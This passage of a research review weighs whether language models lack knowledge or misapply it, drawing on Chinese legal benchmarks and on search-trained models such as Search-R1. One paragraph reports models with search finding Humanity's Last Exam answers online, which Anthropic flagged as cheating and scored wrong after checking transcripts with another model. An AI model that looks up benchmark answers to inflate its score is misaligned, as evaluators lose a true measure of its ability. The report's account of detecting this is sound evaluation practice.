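An answer can reach the right conclusion despite a low statute score. One answer, about a divorced couple's lottery winnings, earned full marks for its conclusion but only 5 out of 20 for statutes. It cited one of the provisions in the marking scheme and left out another.

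One of the failed analyses shows how hard these errors are to classify. A buyer paid 50,000 yuan for cryptocurrency mining machines, received the wrong model and wanted the money back. The correct approach is to check first whether the contract is valid, conclude that it isn't because of restrictions on the trade, and then work out who returns what. The language model skipped the first step, wrote that no law expressly prohibited the sale, and treated the case as an ordinary breach of contract. Shi and colleagues attribute the error to a failure to take the steps in order. The case description supports their view, because it mentioned that the seller knew the state didn't allow such sales. But a model that had never learned the restrictions, or how they affect a contract, could have made the same mistake.

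Thinking modes gave no clear advantage on case analysis. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 64.11% with thinking and 64.01% without, while Qwen3-235B averaged 64.26% with thinking and 65.57% without. However, the prompt asked every model to set out its reasoning, so the models weren't answering directly even with thinking mode off.

### Supplying the provisions

If missing provisions cause most of the errors, putting the right provisions in the prompt should prevent most of those errors. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LEGO* on 723 civil-law questions from China's judicial exam. They gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, the provisions cited in the official explanations. A question can have several correct options, and the model must choose all of them and no others. The table shows accuracy in percent.

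| Instructions to the model | No provisions | Correct provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Give only the answer | 25.45 | 31.12 |
| Think step by step | 29.18 | 34.72 |
| Set out issue, rule, application and conclusion | 31.12 | 37.90 |
| Follow the experts' detailed instructions | – | 41.22 |

Giving the model the correct provisions adds only 5.5 to 6.8 points. When it has the provisions, the experts' instructions add another 10 points over a bare answer, but it still gets almost 60% of the questions wrong.

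This is the clearest evidence in law of errors that facts alone don't fix, but it concerns one small model. The experts' instructions also include legal knowledge and exam technique, not just a method of reasoning. For example, one explains that a clause stating a contract "shall not be deemed invalid solely because" of something is not a ground for invalidity, and another warns against choosing extra options just to be safe.

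LEGO finds the provisions automatically. Legal experts spent seven months building a graph that links 409 descriptions of legal rules to the articles of the Civil Code and records which rules are exceptions to others. For each question, the system retrieves eight articles and adds the experts' instructions. It scored 40.53%, answering only five fewer questions correctly than the same model did when given the correct provisions. In a separate measurement, retrieval with the graph found 72.53% of the correct provisions within its first eight articles. If the full system retrieves about as well, missing about a quarter of the relevant provisions lowered its score very little, which also suggests that this model is limited more by how it applies the law than by which provisions it has.

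Chen and colleagues sorted the remaining errors by the earliest step that made the answer unrecoverable. They list incorrect provision selection first, then prerequisite violation, in which the model applies a rule whose conditions the facts don't meet. Most of the rest came from giving priority to the wrong rule, confusing two legal concepts or overlooking an exception.

Choosing the wrong legal provision is hard to classify as an error of knowledge or of application, because the retrieval step may have missed the right article, or the model may have had it in the prompt and relied on another. In one question, a company dismissed a salesman who kept blank contracts bearing its seal, and the next day he signed one with a customer who checked only the seal. A system with ordinary retrieval answered wrongly, reasoning that he had no authority to sign. The answer depends on the rule of apparent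 authority, which can bind a company to a contract signed by someone who reasonably seemed to represent it. To answer correctly, a model must know the general rule and also recognize that this exception displaces it.

### Checking criminal judgments

In *AR-BENCH* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues tested whether models can find mistakes in Chinese criminal judgments. They altered real judgments to introduce a wrong charge, prison term or fine, then asked the models to detect, classify and correct the error.

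The researchers also varied what Qwen3-Max could read.

| What the model read | Errors detected, accuracy (%) | Errors corrected, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and judgment | 91.79 | 86.30 |
| The same, with the correct reasoning | 97.06 | 97.71 |
| The same, with the correct reasoning and the text of the law | 95.79 | 97.34 |

Adding the relevant articles didn't help. This is only weak evidence that the model already knew the law, because the correct reasoning came with the article numbers and sentencing factors, which covered most of what the articles could add. Scores were also close to the maximum. A fair test would add the articles to the facts and judgment alone, which Li and colleagues didn't do.

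Models specialised in law did worse than general ones. LawLLM-7B detected errors with 26.34% accuracy and Alibaba's Farui-Plus with 48.12%, while the general-purpose Qwen3-8B reached 65.84%. These results do not show that legal training is useless, because LawLLM may have been unable to do the task at all. Its recall, averaged over correct and faulty judgments, was 53.76%, close to the 50% that a model would get by giving the same verdict every time. On the exam questions that Chen and colleagues used, a newer legal model, LegalOne-8B, scored 30.29%, about the same as Qwen3-8B with the issue-and-rule instructions.

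### Noticing that a fact is missing

A model that doubts its memory of a statute could look it up. *LRAS* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined how a model with a search tool handled 705 Chinese bar-exam questions that it had answered wrongly.

| What the model did | Questions | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't search | 503 | 71.3 |
| Searched and was still wrong | 144 | 20.4 |
| Searched and corrected its answer | 58 | 8.2 |

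Search corrected 8.2% of all the errors, but the model chose when to use it. Zhou and colleagues did not make it search on the other 503 questions. If search had worked equally well there, it would have corrected about 29% of all the errors. The paper describes 8.2% as the share that search could have corrected, and concludes that the main problem is the model's failure to notice gaps in its knowledge, more than the gaps themselves.

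These counts don't establish the conclusion, though it is plausible. A model that didn't search may have had the right rule and misapplied it, in which case there was no gap in its knowledge to notice. Noticing a gap also usually wasn't enough, since 144 of the 202 searches left the answer wrong. Some of the 58 corrections may be luck, because a model that retries questions it got wrong will get a few right without help.

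Zhou and colleagues built a two-stage training method on this finding. In the first stage, the model learns *whether* to search. They discarded questions that a large Qwen model answered correctly eight times out of eight and generated worked examples for the rest. In these examples, the reasoning pauses for a search when it reaches something uncertain. They removed examples with wrong answers, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to remove those whose search results didn't help. After a human check, 2,675 examples remained for fine-tuning.

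In the second stage, the model learns how to search. The researchers used GRPO to train the fine-tuned model on questions it had got right less than half the time, rewarding correct answers and correct formatting. The fine-tuned models had searched more than once on fewer than 3% of questions, but after reinforcement learning the 4B model did so on 49.7%.

These are average scores on four Chinese legal benchmarks, in percent.

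| Qwen3 model | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 45.2 | 55.9 | 59.6 |
| 8B | 54.4 | 62.0 | 65.1 |
| 14B | 58.9 | 64.1 | 67.5 |

(The paper prints 63.8 for the fine-tuned 14B model, but its four scores average 64.1.)

Both stages helped at every size. But if the untrained models answered without search, part of the gain from the first stage comes from having the tool rather than from learning when to use it. The tool also searches the open web, where published exam questions may appear alongside their answers.

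How the model searches seems to matter most on hard questions. In an earlier comparison, a model's accuracy on a hard set rose from about 35% to 39.0% when the system retrieved documents once at the start, and to 49.2% when the model could search as it reasoned. On an easy set, search raised accuracy only from 83.79% to 88.22%.

### The three views in law

The best evidence in law favours the view that models have stored the facts but don't use them. A reminder containing no legal rule multiplied several models' scores on old-law cases. The models often failed to check when the events happened as much as they failed to retrieve a provision. Failing to check the date is also a failure of legal reasoning, so the second and third views overlap even more here than in medicine.

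Missing knowledge probably still matters, especially for small models. In the case analyses, the statute score rises from 23.76% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to 42.52% for the 235-billion-parameter one, while both score about 90% on extracting facts from the prompt. The reasoning score also rises, from 44.77% to 60.07%, so comparing model sizes alone can't separate missing knowledge from weak reasoning. The completion test from Calderon and colleagues could help, since a statute has an exact wording to complete.

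For the third view, the exam questions show that a small model often can't apply a provision it has been given. None of these studies compared a model before and after training on mathematics, so they don't show that such training fails to help. Despite their problems, the flat LegalBench scores in the transfer experiments are still the more direct evidence on that point.

All five studies use Chinese law. Two cover only civil law, where a single code with numbered articles replaced the earlier statutes on a single day, so it is unusually easy to tell which version a model should have cited. In England or the United States, much of the law is in past judgments, which later courts can narrow or overrule in part, so there may be no old and new article to compare. Models from Chinese developers prefer new law as strongly as American models do, so unfamiliarity with Chinese law doesn't explain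 the preference.

The results depend less on models acting as judges. The wrong-version scores are based on courts' citations, and the main exam results on answer keys. The case analyses werescored by Gemini 3 Pro, which was also one of the models tested. Its marks correlated at 0.81 with those of human experts, which is good enough to compare strong models with weak ones but not to rank models a point or two apart.

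## Looking facts up instead of storing them

A model that can search doesn't need to store every drug's side effects or the date one statute replaced another. It needs to detect when it lacks a fact, find a passage that supplies it, and reason correctly from there. A small model that can do all three, with a good collection of texts to search, might do as well in medicine as a much larger one that has memorised the textbooks.

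### The cognitive core

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI employee, argued for such a model in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. In his account, pretraining gives the model knowledge from the internet and, separately, general methods for solving problems, such as learning from examples in its prompt. He wants to keep the methods and remove most of the knowledge, leaving what he calls a "cognitive core".

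Karpathy's case rests partly on how badly weights store facts. Pretraining compresses trillions of tokens into far fewer parameters, so a model retains only a "hazy recollection" of its training text. Text in the prompt is more like working memory. A model's answers about a book are often roughly right, but they get much better if the prompt includes the relevant chapter. He also thinks memorised text distracts models, which rely on it too much and do badly when a task differs from what is on the internet.

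He guesses that a core could have about a billion parameters, compared with around a trillion for the best models at the time. He says that most internet text is junk and that large models use most of their capacity to memorise it. He suggests that in 20 years a billion-parameter model might hold a productive conversation. It might have to look up a fact, but it would detect that it lacked the fact.

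Karpathy would remove esoteric knowledge from a model but keep a basic curriculum, because a model that looked up every fact couldn't reason on its own. In medicine, it is hard to separate the basic from the esoteric. For example, most people would consider the link between cisplatin and hearing loss esoteric, but an oncologist would consider it basic.

### Knowing what to look up

The classic reply comes from education and predates language models. In *'You Can Always Look It Up' ... Or Can You?*, Hirsch (2000) argues that people can look something up successfully only if they already know a good deal about the subject. He cites children who consulted a dictionary and then wrote sentences such as "Mrs. Morrow stimulated the soup," and studies in which experts learned more from reference works than novices did, although the novices had more to learn.

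Part of Hirsch's explanation doesn't apply to language models. He says people can take in only three or four new items before they start forgetting, whereas a model can keep thousands of words in its context. A model, even a small one, also has a larger vocabulary than a child.

A model can still have difficulty choosing a query. To search for cancer drugs that damage hearing, it must first identify chemotherapy as a possible cause of the patient's ringing ears. If it attributes the ringing to an infection, it will search for ear infections and find accurate but useless passages. The exam question about the dismissed salesman poses the same problem in law, because a model that has never encountered apparent authority is unlikely to search for it.

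In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that Karpathy's cognitive-core hypothesis is wrong because knowledge is integral to thinking. He says that a version of himself with equal intelligence but far less knowledge would effectively be "kind of dumb". He accepts that carrying extra knowledge takes more computation, so a small model may be the practical choice for many tasks.

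Mowshowitz does share one of the observations behind Karpathy's view. While writing a small ChatGPT clone, Karpathy replaced a standard component with his own version, and coding models kept trying to use the standard one. Mowshowitz has also seen models repeat a mistake because it matches what they expect, but he thinks a better model would handle such cases with its knowledge intact.

Karpathy and Hirsch would both keep basic knowledge, so the disagreement is about how much specialist knowledge a good searcher needs. Testing this properly would require models that reason equally well but know different amounts. Comparing small models with large ones isn't enough, because larger models usually know more and reason better.

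### How search enters reinforcement learning

Developers can give a model a search tool and instructions, or they can train it to search. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) does this training with reinforcement learning, and *ReSearch* (2025), which appeared the same month, uses much the same approach. Neither method needs worked examples of good searches.

In Search-R1, the model reasons until it writes a query between two markers. The software runs the query and adds the top three passages to the context. The model then continues, and can search again or give its final answer. The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, with no separate reward for a good query.

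*TrustMed-RL* (2026) applies this retrieval procedure to clinical diagnosis, with at most three searches per case. The table shows a possible rollout on the bladder question, with invented queries and reasoning.

| Step | Text added to the context | Who supplies it | Used in the update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ringing began after chemotherapy, so the drug may have caused it. | Model | Yes |
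| 2 | Query: bladder cancer chemotherapy hearing loss | Model | Yes |
| 3 | Three passages, one of which says that cisplatin can damage hearing | Search engine | No |
| 4 | The drug is probably cisplatin. The question asks how it treats the tumour. | Model | Yes |
| 5 | Query: cisplatin mechanism of action | Model | Yes |
| 6 | Three passages, one of which says that cisplatin cross-links DNA | Search engine | No |
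| 7 | Answer: cross-linking of DNA | Model | Yes |

The answer is right, so training makes the model's reasoning and both of its queries more likely. In another rollout, the model might start with the query "chemotherapy mechanism of action", find passages about taxanes and answer wrongly. Training would make that query less likely.

The last column is the main change to the training algorithm. Let *ℓₜ* be the usual loss for token *t*, and let *mₜ* be 1 if the model wrote that token and 0 if it came from a retrieved passage. The loss for a rollout is then

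$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum_t m_t\,\ell_t}{\sum_t m_t}$$

If the model writes 150 tokens and the search engine adds 600, only the model's 150 affect the update, because the search engine's tokens are masked. Without the mask, a correct answer would also train the model to produce the retrieved passages, and a wrong answer would train it not to produce them, even if they were entirely true.

The mask also prevents the model from learning the passages' facts by training on their text. The model could still learn a fact it repeats in its own reasoning, as in step 4, but the training mostly teaches it how to find and use information.

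Search also reduces the chance that every rollout on a question is wrong, in which case the model has nothing to learn from. If search raises the success rate of each rollout from 0.5% to 20%, the chance that at least one of eight rollouts is correct rises from 4% to 83%.

### What the training adds

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, with Wikipedia as the source for looking up facts. They tested the models on these two datasets and five others. The results below are for the 7B model and show the percentage of answers that exactly match the answer key.

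| Method | Natural Questions | PopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 13.4 | 14.0 | 18.3 | 3.1 | 18.1 |
| Retrieve once, then answer | 34.9 | 39.2 | 29.9 | 5.8 | 30.4 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 29.7 | 20.2 | 24.2 | 8.3 | 27.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with search, no mask | 38.8 | 39.1 | 32.5 | 10.8 | 34.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with search and mask | 48.0 | 45.7 | 43.3 | 19.6 | 43.1 |

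The mask alone adds almost 9 points to the average. Search-R1's 12.7-point advantage over retrieving once is harder to interpret, because the model in the second row had no training on these datasets. Some of the advantage probably comes from learning the expected form of answer, as in Ma and Hewitt's TriviaQA results. The comparison with reinforcement learning without search is fairer, since both models trained on the same questions, and the difference there is 15.5 points.

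Training adds more to retrieval when a question needs several facts. On PopQA, where the answer is one obscure fact, a single retrieval more than doubles the score of direct answering, and training adds only 6.5 points to that. On HotpotQA, which needs several facts, training adds 13.4 points. A model can use the question itself as the query when it needs only one fact, but it has to plan its searches when one fact leads to another.

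The 43.1% in the table is also the best of four runs. Jin and colleagues used PPO, GRPO's predecessor, for that run. The same model averaged 35.0% with GRPO, whose rewards collapsed after many steps. An instruction-tuned version averaged 38.5% with PPO and 39.6% with GRPO. All four runs beat both single retrieval and reinforcement learning without search, but by very different margins.

Smaller models gained less. The best 3B model averaged 33.6%, compared with 27.0% for single retrieval. This is weak evidence that searching may not make up for a very small model's lack of knowledge, though the 3B model may also reason less well.

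### Searching the medical literature

Later systems search medical and scientific libraries instead of Wikipedia. *PaperSearchQA* (2026) trains models in the same way to search 16 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. TrustMed-RL's library has 29.65 million passages. Most are PubMed abstracts, and the rest come from 18 textbooks and StatPearls, a medical reference work.

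These libraries are much bigger than the model Karpathy imagines. The abstracts in PaperSearchQA take up 23 gigabytes, and one of the search indexes takes up another 93. A billion parameters, at the usual two bytes each, take up about 2 gigabytes. A model that looks facts up therefore still needs them stored somewhere outside its weights. But a library is far easier to update than a model. TrustMed-RL's library includes PubMed updates up to 30 July 2026, which its developers could add without retraining anything.

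### How far search can take a small model

Searching well is harder for small models than the cognitive-core argument implies. In *Search, Do not Guess*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave search tools to Qwen3 models of several sizes and found that the smallest searched less than the larger ones, although it stored fewer facts. They tried to correct this in the 1.7B model through distillation, without reinforcement learning, and tested the model on general questions that need several facts.

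In ordinary distillation, the small model copied successful searches by a 32B teacher. But the teacher sometimes relied on memory, so the small model learned to do the same without having the teacher's knowledge. Liu and colleagues then kept only the examples in which the teacher looked everything up, removing any that contained phrases such as "I remember". The scores below measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one. BrowseComp-Plus is a harder search test.

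| Model | Searches per question | HotpotQA | Bamboogle | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, no added training | 1.72 | 42.3 | 50.6 | 3.2 |
| 1.7B, ordinary distillation | 1.89 | 47.9 | 53.2 | 10.1 |
| 1.7B, trained to always search | 2.47 | 57.6 | 70.6 | 10.0 |
| 8B, no added training | – | 58.2 | 71.5 | 16.0 |
| 32B teacher | 3.02 | 60.3 | 73.1 | 21.0 |

On HotpotQA and Bamboogle, the small model nearly matched one almost five times its size. This supports Karpathy's view that search can replace a lot of stored knowledge. On BrowseComp-Plus, however, training the small model to always search did not improve on ordinary distillation, and the teacher scored twice as high as the small model.

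Liu and colleagues also gave a 1.7B model the evidence its teacher had found for 926 questions that the teacher had answered correctly. The model got 74.7% right. They compare this with 47.9% and conclude that finding information is a bigger obstacle than reasoning. But the 47.9% appears to come from a different set of questions, which the teacher hadn't necessarily answered correctly, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The model still missed a quarter of the questions. It may have reasoned incorrectly on some, and others may have required a fact that the teacher had supplied from memory.

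### Frontier models with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects. Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, according to a web page titled *Humanity's Last Exam* that summarises Anthropic's results. Tools raised the score by 7.9 points, or about 200 questions, equal to roughly 18% of the number the model missed without them.

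This can't all be attributed to search, because the tools also included code execution, which can help with calculations whether or not the model lacks a fact. The model could also work for up to 3 million tokens, with software condensing its context along the way. To isolate the effect of search, Anthropic would have to test the model with search alone and with code alone, under the same token limit.

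The exam may also understate how much search helps with ordinary specialist questions. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), the exam's creators required questions that a quick internet search couldn't answer, and rejected any that models at the time got right. One question asks who Jason's maternal great-grandfather was in Greek mythology, which a model could answer by looking up the family tree one generation at a time. Another asks about the forces on a block that slides along a rail while attached to a rod, which calls for mechanics more than facts.

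With search, the model may also find the exam's answers online. Anthropic blocked known sources that discuss the exam, had Claude Opus 4.6 check the transcripts, and marked confirmed cases of cheating as wrong. In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) lowered that model's score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better check flagged three more cases. Three questions out of 2,500 are worth 0.12 percentage points, so these cases barely change the score, though a check can miss others.

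Better models have raised scores far more than tools have. When the exam launched in January 2025, the best score was 8.3%, from OpenAI's o1. Mythos Preview has since reached 56.8% without looking anything up. These scores can't show whether newer models know more, recall more or reason better. But using search to make up for o1's weaknesses would probably have helped a developer much less than waiting for a better model.

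### Failing to notice a gap

Karpathy's core depends on a model recognizing what it doesn't know. Liu and colleagues tested this by letting models answer from memory the queries they were most confident about and search for answers to the rest. The table shows how many points each model lost on HotpotQA.

| Share of queries answered from memory | 32B model | 1.7B model trained to always search |
|---|---|---|
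| 5% | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 15.0 |
| 20% | 5.2 | 22.0 |

The large model could answer 10% of its queries from memory without losing accuracy, but the small model lost accuracy even on the 5% it was most confident about. Liu and colleagues conclude that small models should always search. Their small model is already larger than the core Karpathy describes, though he was predicting what such models could do in 20 years.

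Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily teach a model to judge what it knows either. *AdaSearch* (2025) retested the 7B model that Jin and colleagues released and found that it searched on every question, including those it could have answered from memory. The reward Jin and colleagues used doesn't penalise unnecessary searches. In medicine, an unnecessary search usually does less harm than a wrong dose, so always searching may be a sensible rule. But a model that always searches still has to identify which fact it needs. In LRAS, the legal model's answer was still wrong after most of the searches it chose to make.

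### Wrong sources and ignored ones

A search can also return nothing useful or something false. When Liu and colleagues replaced 10% of the search results with failed ones, the models without always-search training lost 12.1 points, while those with it lost about 2, so the latter seem to have learned to try again.

A model can tell from a failed search that it has to look elsewhere, but a passage that states the wrong dose as fact gives it no such warning. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes accurate sources, so its resistance to failed searches is little evidence that it would resist false information. A direct test would replace a correct passage with one that is identical except for a false fact, then compare the model's answers with its closed-book answers to the same questions. If the model was right from memory but switched to the false answer after reading the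 passage, the search made its answer worse.

The opposite failure is to find the right passage and ignore it. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) argues that rewarding only the final answer encourages this, because a model can retrieve evidence, guess from memory and still earn the reward. The paper therefore bases the reward partly on whether the answer is faithful to the evidence.

That fix could make false sources more dangerous, because a model that always follows what it reads will also follow a passage that gives the wrong dose. Rewarding correct final answers penalises this mistake, but the model can learn from the penalty only if its training library contains false passages. To learn when to rely on a source, a model probably needs training on good and bad passages, with rewards for both correct answers and faithful use of good evidence.

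### Answers that no passage contains

Each MuSiQue question chains together simpler ones, so a model usually has to combine several passages to answer it. Search-R1 raised the 7B model's score on MuSiQue from 5.8% with single retrieval to 19.6%. The model still got about four in five questions wrong, though exact matching somewhat overstates its errors.

Even MuSiQue is easier than much professional work in that each link in the chain is a fact stated in some passage. Medicine also requires drawing conclusions from conflicting evidence. About 98% of the passages in TrustMed-RL's library are abstracts, which often report single studies. The model receives at most nine passages per case, three from each of three searches. If the studies disagree about a treatment, the model has to determine which study's patients most resemble the one in the question.

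Whether a seller delivered "promptly", as the contract requires, is even harder to settle by search. A model might find the governing statute and several judgments about late deliveries, but none will be about this seller, these goods and a delay of nine days. The model has to decide which earlier cases are similar enough to matter, and a search engine that ranks passages by their resemblance to a query can only partly help with that.
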